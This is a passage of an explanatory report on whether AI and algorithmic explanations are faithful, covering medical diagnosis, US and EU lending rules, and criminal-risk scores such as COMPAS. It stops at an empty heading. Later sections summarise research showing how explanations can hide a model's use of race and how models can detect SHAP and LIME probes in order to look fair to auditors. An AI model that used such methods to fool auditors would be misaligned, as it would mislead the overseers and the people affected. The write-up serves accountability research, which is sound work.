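Unlike GPT-4V in the skin study, GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnoses, so its explanations could have been faithful, but the researchers didn't test whether they were. They call the step-by-step format a chain of thought, but in their published example GPT-4 names the disease, a cancer that had spread from the eye, before it lists its reasons, so the explanation is post hoc. One reason is headed "Pathological Confirmation". The patient's description mentions that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but not what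 the tissue showed.

Radiologists didn't seem to mind mistakes in the AI's explanations. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step explanation contained mistakes, compared with 90.8% if the explanation was also right. They apparently judged the diagnosis against the scan and their own knowledge, and gave the explanation much less weight. That fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

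Language-model explanations were the least useful format in the trial of physicians looking at skin and the most useful in the trial of radiologists looking at scans. These results may not conflict, because the participants, tasks and AI models all differed and the physicians' results were too uncertain to rank the formats. Another study of skin cancer, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), found that explanations improved dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points compared with AI that gave none. Explanations can probably help specialists a little, but nobody has shown that faithfulness is the reason.

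### What patients can use

Patients are in a weaker position than doctors because they often can't judge the diagnosis or the evidence for it. Afolabi and colleagues also ran a small survey in which five doctors and ten members of the public rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the chatbots, but the public rated them about equally. The public tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors thought them more accurate and complete.

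Most patients would have no use for a full account of how a classifier weighed the colours in a photograph, but they could use simpler faithful statements, such as "this app used one photograph and none of your medical history" or "this diagnosis was a close call". Both statements describe the system and give the patient a reason to see a doctor. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend showing patients how uncertain the AI is and presenting its diagnosis as preliminary.

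Convincing explanations can also make a doctor's work harder. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department about the skin study, describes patients who arrive already sure of an AI's wrong diagnosis. Their doctor then has to diagnose them and also convince them that the AI was wrong.

### What US regulators ask for

US law gives developers of medical software a reason to let doctors check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA's device rules don't apply to it. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. It also can't analyse medical images, so AI that reads scans or photographs of skin still counts as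 a device, however good its explanations are. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't legally binding, sets out what "the basis" should include. In plain language, the developer should describe:

- what the software is for and which patients it suits
- what information it uses
- how the developer built it, and on what data
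- how well it did in clinical studies
- anything relevant that is missing or uncertain about the particular patient

Most of this describes the system as a whole, and much of it is the evidence London and Ghassemi and colleagues would want. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software's logic applied to their patient, which requires some faithfulness. But its recommendations don't include testing whether a generated explanation matches the model's computation. A language model could cite the right clinical guideline for a recommendation it reached some other way. The doctor could still check the recommendation against the guideline, and for one patient that may be enough.

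The list of inputs is more valuable than it looks. A developer can easily make it faithful, and the doctor in the epilepsy example would have learned from it that the software had access to appointment dates, though not how much they mattered.

The FDA doesn't think doctors can properly review software's recommendations in a hurry, because over-reliance gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore be exempt from the device rules, but software that predicts one within 24 hours won't be. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, criticizes the agency for still not explaining which decisions count as time-critical.

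Developers can therefore either make their software's advice reviewable, if it is the kind that qualifies, or accept regulation as a device and supply whatever evidence the FDA requires. This is a sensible compromise between explanation and testing, but Lunde's figures suggest that the testing is often less demanding than it must be for London's argument to hold.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that the paper proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The more independently a device acts, the less chance a doctor has to read its explanation before the device affects the patient.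 For devices that act largely on their own, a faithful explanation would mainly help the people who test them beforehand or investigate after something goes wrong.

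## Must a lender's stated reasons be the real ones?

A lender in the United States that turns down an application must tell the applicant the actual reasons for its decision. Faithful explanations have therefore been a legal requirement in lending since long before current AI.

Lenders must send an *adverse action notice* giving their reasons when they refuse credit, close a borrower's account or make its terms worse. Congress introduced the requirement in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, administers the detailed rules, which are called Regulation B.

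### What the notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the passing score.

The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if applicants would think it irrelevant. If a principal reason was the age of the applicant's car, the lender has to write "age of automobile". It can't substitute "insufficient income", even though many applicants would find that more plausible.

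The rule doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new. The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders must also take the reasons from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If a computer passes an application and a loan officer then rejects it, the applicant must get the officer's reasons, so the duty covers human decisions too. A lender cannot simply copy out the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, because it may have refused the loan for a different reason.

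### Why Congress wanted the reasons

The notice is meant to deter discrimination, help applicants improve their chances, and expose mistakes. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces these main purposes to a 1976 Senate report and later court decisions.

Deterrence most obviously depends on faithfulness. A lender that has to explain each refusal should be less willing to reject people for their race or sex. But as Shanklin and colleagues point out, this works only if the lender has to give its real reasons, since otherwise it could hide them behind innocent ones. Even then, the lender writes its own notices, and applicants can't tell a false reason from a true one, so the threat of exposure is credible only if someone else can inspect the lender's system.

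Applicants need to know what to change to improve their chances. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, quotes Congress's examples of reasons for denying credit: a short time in the area, a recent change of job, or too much debt. Someone who learns that a new job was the problem can wait a year and apply again.

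Applicants can also spot mistakes, because they know whether they changed jobs or missed a payment. If the credit report includes a stranger's unpaid debt, a notice that lists unpaid debts as a reason for the denial gives the applicant a reason to check the report.

### What has changed since 2022

In a 2022 circular on lenders that use black-box models, the CFPB concluded that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. An endnote adds that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The circular didn't specify how to check it.

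A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample forms. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that people in that profession will earn less in future. Vague reasons can also break the rule. If a card company cuts a customer's limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is unlikely to be specific enough.

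Neither circular is still in effect. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives only general reasons, mainly that the bureau now wants guidance only where it is necessary and makes compliance easier. It doesn't object specifically to either circular, and it says the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

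Withdrawing the circulars didn't change lenders' legal duty, because the circulars had only interpreted it. The sentence about factors "actually considered or scored" comes from the official interpretation, which wasn't withdrawn. But the duty may matter less in practice, since the CFPB announced at the same time that it was reducing enforcement to what the law strictly requires. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce the law.

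In April 2026 the bureau issued a rule that changed Regulation B itself. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its summary of the regulation, the rule did three things:

- It ended liability for *disparate impact*, which had covered some policies that harm a protected group even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

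The rule left the duty to send notices in place. It took effect on 21 July, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations challenged all three changes in a lawsuit filed in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

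The end of disparate-impact liability makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose a model gives heavy weight to how long people have lived at their address, and this excludes far more applicants of one race than another. The lender faithfully writes "length of residence" on the notice. Under the bureau's new reading of the law, the applicant would need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, which the notice doesn't provide.

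Bank regulators haven't filled the gap left by the circulars. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title comes from the US government's new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

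Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, since US applicants already have a legal right to reasons and an auditor could find out whether those reasons are true.

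### Whom should the lender compare the applicant with?

Even an honest lender has to choose which reasons to call the principal ones. The simplest systems are scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. A lender can see how many points an applicant got for each factor, but the number *lost* depends on what score the lender compares it with.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for everyone who applied. The two methods can produce different notices, as in the invented example below.

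| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 33 | 40 |

Late payments are the biggest shortfall under both methods. A lender that gives two reasons would add credit history under the first method, where the gap is 15 points for credit history and 8 for existing debt. Under the second, it would add existing debt, where the gap is 15 points for debt and 7 for credit history, and both notices would accurately describe the same scorecard.

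Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare the applicant with people close to the passing mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused someone it might have approved. That seems right, since an applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what separates them from the people who barely got one. A comparison with everybody could direct them to the wrong problem.

### How Shapley values select the reasons

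Complex models are harder to explain because their factors can interact. A high card balance might matter little for someone with a long credit history but a lot for someone with a short one, so the balance doesn't add or subtract a fixed number of points.

Many developers deal with this using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile, and the "members" are the factors. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure of this kind that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed for writing notices. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure runs as follows:

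1. Group related pieces of data into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Start with the reference profile and switch its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the risk score.
4. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average the increases for each factor. The averages are the Shapley values.
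5. Name the factors with the largest averages as the principal reasons.

The risk score in this procedure is the logarithm of the odds of default:

risk score = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the applicant will default. Each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above a certain level.

### A faithful notice that misses the best advice

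Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of one's credit limit) raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 on their own, and recent inquiries (other lenders' checks on the applicant's record) raise it by 2.5.

The four factors can switch in 24 orders. Utilisation switches after credit history in 12 of them, completing the pair and adding 4, and switches before it in the other 12, adding nothing. Its average is therefore 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 for credit history. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order, so those are their averages.

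| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score from correcting it alone | Named in a two-reason notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | No |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | No |

The Shapley values add up to 9.5, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference profile. A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would remove all 4 points that those two add only in combination, which is more than correcting either listed factor would remove.

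An applicant could miss out on a loan because the notice omits their high utilisation. Suppose their score is 3.5 points too high for approval. Lowering their utilisation would be enough by itself, and they might manage it in a month by paying off a card. Correcting only the late payments or only the inquiries would leave them above the limit. If the high utilisation was a reporting error, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

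The notice is faithful if its reasons are supposed to be the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap, but not if they are supposed to be the factors whose correction would help most. Researchers' measures of faithfulness often conflict in this way. The official wording doesn't settle the matter here, because the CFPB requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons without defining how to divide a joint effect. But an applicant would naturally read the notice as advice about what to fix, and it falls short as advice.

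The obvious fix, ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help, also gives poor advice to someone willing to correct two. It selects credit history and utilisation, but after the first correction the second adds nothing, so the total gain is 4 points. Correcting the two factors in the Shapley notice gains 5.5 points. The best pair, utilisation and late payments, gains 7, but neither rule selects it.

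Shanklin and colleagues describe another case in which single corrections do worse. Suppose a model adds 8 points if an applicant has either a bankruptcy or an unpaid court debt, and this applicant has both. Removing only one leaves the 8 points in place, so ranking by single corrections gives each a value of zero and could leave the largest problem out of the notice. Shapley values would give each 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose single corrections as a replacement, but ask lenders that use Shapley values to justify how they treat joint effects.

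A lender in the four-factor example could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which is within the number the bureau considers helpful. Real models may use dozens of factors, so a notice will usually have to leave some out. A lender could still test each candidate notice by checking how the score would change if the applicant corrected everything on it. This would catch the worst advice, though it wouldn't always reveal the easiest correction, since nobody can quickly lengthen a credit history.

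### Can a lender choose the reasons that suit it?

If several notices are defensible, a lender may prefer the one that causes it the least trouble. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about adversarial contexts, where the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant may want to challenge a decision that the lender wants to stand.

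Their argument is roughly that a complex model's decision has no single correct short explanation, so the result depends on the explanation method, its settings and the reference data, all of which the lender controls. The applicant sees only the explanation the lender selected and can't tell whether another method would have given a more embarrassing one. An outside examiner with full access to the model could investigate, but could also test the model directly and would have little need for the lender's explanation.

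In the four-factor example, the lender could defend a notice about late payments by citing shares of the gap, or a notice about utilisation by citing single corrections. It doesn't have to falsify anything or build a system designed to mislead. If it suspects that its utilisation data is unreliable, it has an incentive to use Shapley values, because applicants who never hear about utilisation won't complain about it.

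This is a serious objection to letting lenders choose freely, but it doesn't make notices useless. A regulator could require each lender to choose its method and reference profile in advance, use them for every applicant and publish its reasons for choosing them. The lender then couldn't pick a convenient reason for each applicant, though it might still pick the method that suited it best overall. Shanklin and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the choices behind a measure of faithfulness, so that others can challenge them.

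A simpler model would also leave less room for choice. If a scorecard only adds up points, a factor's Shapley value is exactly the change in score from correcting that factor alone, so the conflict in the four-factor example disappears. The lender would still have to choose a reference, as the two official methods show.

### Language models as lenders

A lender could also have a language model assess an application and then write the notice. The notice would probably be clear and polite, but the lender would still need evidence that its stated reasons were accurate.

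AlMarri and colleagues tested such explanations in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025). They asked language models to predict loan defaults, without training them for the task, and to explain which factors mattered. They also estimated Shapley values for the predictions using SHAP, a common method. The models picked out some important financial warning signs, but their explanations often disagreed with the estimated values.

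This is a reason for caution, though not proof that the self-explanations were unfaithful. In the four-factor example, a model that named high utilisation as its main reason would disagree with the Shapley values but still correctly predict what a correction would achieve. A lender can test that claim by lowering the utilisation figure and rerunning the application several times. If the decision rarely changes, "high utilisation" is probably not a good reason to put in the notice.

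### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, an applicant refused by an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated the customer a poor risk.

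In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. The Court requires some faithfulness and some clarity, whereas the US rule would accept three unexplained words if they were accurate.

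The Court also suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual would help the applicant in the four-factor example, because "With lower utilisation, we would have approved you" includes the advice that the Shapley notice left out. But a decision can have many counterfactuals, so Bordt and colleagues' worry about who chooses them still applies.

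Companies can't refuse to give an explanation simply by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The court or authority is also better placed than the customer to question the information.

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but the Court has interpreted this category broadly. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

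Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies where an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human has the final say. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, has eight areas:

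- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity (which Article 86 leaves out)
- education, including admissions and marking
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring, public benefits, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list is organized by field, like Agarwal and colleagues' chart, but it puts marking software alongside credit scoring. A student who got a C from such software might therefore have a right to know why. The Act regulates most medical AI mainly through product-safety rules instead of listing it, so Article 86 generally doesn't cover it.

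Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with the rules on high-risk uses. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it relies on their definition of a high-risk system. Applicants therefore probably can't count on it before then, and the GDPR gives them the more dependable right in the meantime.

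## Do courts need faithful explanations of criminal-risk scores?

A US lender that refuses someone a car loan has to give its actual reasons, but no comparable federal rule covers the risk scores judges use when deciding whether to keep people in jail.

A criminal-risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime (*recidivism*) or miss a court date within a set period. Judges use these scores as advice when they decide whether to release people before trial, and parole boards do the same when they consider releasing prisoners early. Some judges also use them at sentencing, though *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) says they have played only a minor role there.

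Courts in Florida, Wisconsin and several other states have used COMPAS, a commercial system that turns a 137-item questionnaire into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Its maker keeps the formula secret. Kentucky and New Jersey use the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is public.

Like a loan officer with a default forecast, a judge can't check whether a risk score is right before deciding, so both the judge and the defendant have good reason to ask what it is based on. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current charge is. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier record and scored 1, the lowest score. A judge who assumed the score accounted for the seriousness of the charge would underestimate the danger.

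### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts shouldn't rely on explanations of black-box models at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation of a black-box model is usually another, simpler model that imitates it.
2. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would be the same as the original, and the court could use it and discard the original.
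3. Any other imitation is wrong about some people. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
4. Nobody can be sure which explanations are wrong, so nobody can safely trust any of them.
5. Courts should therefore use interpretable models, which come with their own faithful explanations.

This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate a whole model, but some explanations are much narrower. The statement "Without the 2015 arrest, your score would have been 4 instead of 7" can be exactly true without describing the rest of the formula, and anyone with access to the system can test it by deleting the arrest and recalculating the score. Rudin replies, correctly, that such counterfactuals don't help a judge who needs to combine the score with facts outside the database, but the defendant may only want to know whether the arrest mattered.

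A judge can also catch some of the errors in step 3 by comparing the imitation's prediction for this defendant with the original's. But if both predict the same thing for different reasons, the judge won't see the error this way.

### How much accuracy would courts give up?

Rudin's remedy is attractive only if interpretable models predict about as well as the alternatives. Her main example is a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

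- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can also see that the model treats a man of 19 differently from a woman of 19, and can argue about whether it should.

Wang and colleagues, who include Rudin, ran a larger comparison on about 2,000 people from Broward County and 250,000 records from Kentucky. They predicted six types of crime over six months and over two years. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random person who reoffended as riskier than a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 50%. On every task, the best interpretable model and the best complex one were within 2.6 percentage points of each other. The best interpretable models also beat COMPAS and the Public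 Safety Assessment on most tasks.

One of their models for Broward fits in a small table:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the time of the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

A formula converts the points into the probability of a new charge within two years:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

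The estimated risk is 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A 40-year-old with a recent charge and four earlier misdemeanours has two points. If somebody else committed one of those misdemeanours, the defendant can show the judge that the estimate should be 27% instead of 50%.

In Kentucky, however, tables like this one predicted less well than the other kinds of interpretable model, and they did slightly worse than the Public Safety Assessment on general reoffending over two years. One of the stronger Kentucky models adds up 28 yes-or-no conditions based on 14 facts. A lawyer could check it line by line, but few judges could remember all of it at once. The claim that interpretable models match complex ones therefore depends partly on how complex a model can be and still count as interpretable.

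Complex models had a small advantage in Kentucky, where one of them scored highest on every task. But its lead over the best interpretable model was less than one point for predictions over two years. Using a model trained in the wrong place reduced accuracy far more. When Wang and colleagues trained models in one of the two places and tested them in the other, accuracy on general reoffending typically fell by 3.5 to 12 points.

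Text provides a better case for complexity. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied low-security correctional facilities where ordinary records were of little use in predicting who would reoffend. Measurements that AI extracted from the residents' messages to one another predicted reoffending much better. A simple formula could include such a measurement, but its most important input would then be unreadable because a language model would have produced it.

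Language models' general knowledge doesn't seem to help much in predicting reoffending. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's predictions added nothing to what researchers could already predict from the court records, although those records weren't very predictive either.

Supporters of complex models also cite Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York bail decisions. According to *Judge AI* (2026), their machine-learning model was significantly better than judges with the same information at predicting which defendants would flee. That is a reason to give judges a score, but it doesn't show whether the score needs a complex model, because the study compared the model with judges.

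### An explanation built to leave out race

An explanation can agree with a model almost perfectly and still hide the thing people most want to know. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, demonstrated this with a bail classifier that they designed to be objectionable:

1. They recruited 47 law students, all of whom said they knew at least something about bail decisions. The students looked at 37 facts recorded about defendants and chose which ones a model should and shouldn't use. Race and gender were the most unwanted. The most wanted were earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.
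2. The researchers trained a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the wanted facts. One of its rules labelled a Black man risky if he didn't pay rent.
3. They generated three explanations of the classifier, each a list of if-then rules that imitated its predictions without copying its workings.
4. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

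The agreement column shows *fidelity*, the share of defendants for whom the explanation and the classifier make the same prediction. Despite the name, high fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender? | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates? | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
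| An explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its real rules. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratio is imprecise because each group had only about ten people. The 9.1% is presumably one student out of 11, and if one more had said yes, the ratio would have halved. Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the gap, and mentioning the wanted facts may have added a little.

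The researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning apparently didn't help. Working judges might be harder to mislead than students, but they might also have less time, since these students could take as long as they liked.

The remaining six students used an interactive tool that let them explore different explanations, including how the classifier treated people of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask.

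### Matching every prediction with the wrong cause

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can agree with a model every time and still be misleading. Their proof uses two facts that always go together. In an invented example, a model's only rule could be that Black defendants are high-risk, while the explanation says that defendants who have missed a court date are high-risk. If every Black defendant in the court's past records has missed a date and no white defendant has, the explanation matches the model on every record without mentioning race.

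| Defendant | Race | Missed a court date? | Model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case A | Black | Yes | High | High |
| Past case B | Black | Yes | High | High |
| Past case C | White | No | Low | Low |
| Past case D | White | No | Low | Low |
| New case E | Black | No | High | Low |
| New case F | White | Yes | Low | High |

The explanation has perfect fidelity on the past cases and would reassure most people. Only the new cases show that it names the wrong cause. An auditor with access to the model could discover this without waiting for new cases, by changing only the race in case A and seeing the prediction switch to low.

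Real records rarely contain one perfect stand-in for race, but weaker clues, such as where someone lives and how often the police have arrested them, can indicate race when combined, so deleting race from a file may not hide it. Some prosecutors now decide on charges from police reports with racial information blacked out. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) uses language models to check whether the remaining text in such reports still contains clues that the arrested person isn't white.

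A dishonest developer can also hide a model's bias from SHAP and a similar method called LIME, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Both methods feed the model altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial inputs and made unbiased predictions for them, while still discriminating against real people. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from this and related work that post hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. That seems right for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but an auditor who can inspect the model itself has better options.

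Faithful explanations don't guarantee fair decisions. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used a method meant to weaken stereotypes to retrain a model that classifies European human-rights cases. The retrained model treated demographic groups no more equally than before, and its explanations scored worse on sufficiency, a standard test of faithfulness. A court that wants to know whether a system treats groups equally has to measure that directly.

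### What did COMPAS rely on?

Critics of a secret system can also be misled by unfaithful explanations, including ones they produce themselves. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County and accused the system of bias against Black defendants. It had two main pieces of evidence:

- Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as medium or high risk almost twice as often as white people.
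- In a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record.

Rudin and colleagues dispute the regression because it assumed that each extra year of age changes the result by the same amount. COMPAS's documentation described age in a similar way, but they found evidence that the documentation was wrong. The score of a person with no record and the least risky answers should depend only on age, so they looked at the lowest scores at each age. These scores formed a curve rather than the straight line the documentation implied. The raw score for violent crime fell by about 0.2 a year up to age 22, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

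A straight line fits that curve badly, especially for the youngest defendants, and in Broward Black defendants were younger on average than white ones. The regression could therefore have attributed some of the effect of youth to race. When Rudin and colleagues removed their estimate of the age effect from the score, knowing a defendant's race reduced the error in predicting the rest by only about 2%. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

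They acknowledge that their own account of COMPAS is partly guesswork. They did not have defendants' answers to its 12 questions about work and education or its 10 about drug use. One question is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If Black and white defendants tend to answer differently, COMPAS could give them different scores without using race.

Some of ProPublica's findings, such as the difference in how often Black and white defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk, don't depend on how COMPAS works. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model using only age produces a similar difference, so the difference doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race. But they go too far when they call the comparison invalid, since a person wrongly labelled high-risk because of their age may still spend months in jail.

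Rudin and colleagues are probably right that ProPublica's regression didn't reveal what COMPAS relied on, but the difference in wrong labels remains a serious complaint. They and ProPublica would have had much less to argue about if the company had published its formula. Judging by the documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and would count as an interpretable model if the formula were public. In such a case the court needs the formula rather than an explanation method.

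### The Loomis case

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison in a case involving a drive-by shooting, the judge cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for reoffending, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis asked for the COMPAS formula and argued that using the report violated his right to due process, because he couldn't challenge the scientific validity of a secret formula and because COMPAS took his gender into account.

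In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, holding that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits and noting that the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and reports that include one must also include a warning to the judge about its weaknesses, including its secrecy. The decision was 7–0, and COMPAS's developer says he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

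Judges may find the warnings hard to heed. Law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely. A judge who is warned that the formula is secret also can't tell from that warning whether a particular score is too high, or by how much.

The Wisconsin court thought it helped that Loomis could check the information that went into his score. But checking wasn't enough for Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone made a mistake on his COMPAS form. Rudin and colleagues report that he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. With a public formula, he could have corrected the entry and recalculated his score.

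Such mistakes are probably common. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a form has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one. Most will make little difference, but only someone who knows the formula can tell which ones matter. This is the best argument for requiring faithful explanations in court, and it applies even if the score is accurate on average and treats every group alike.

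### The European ban

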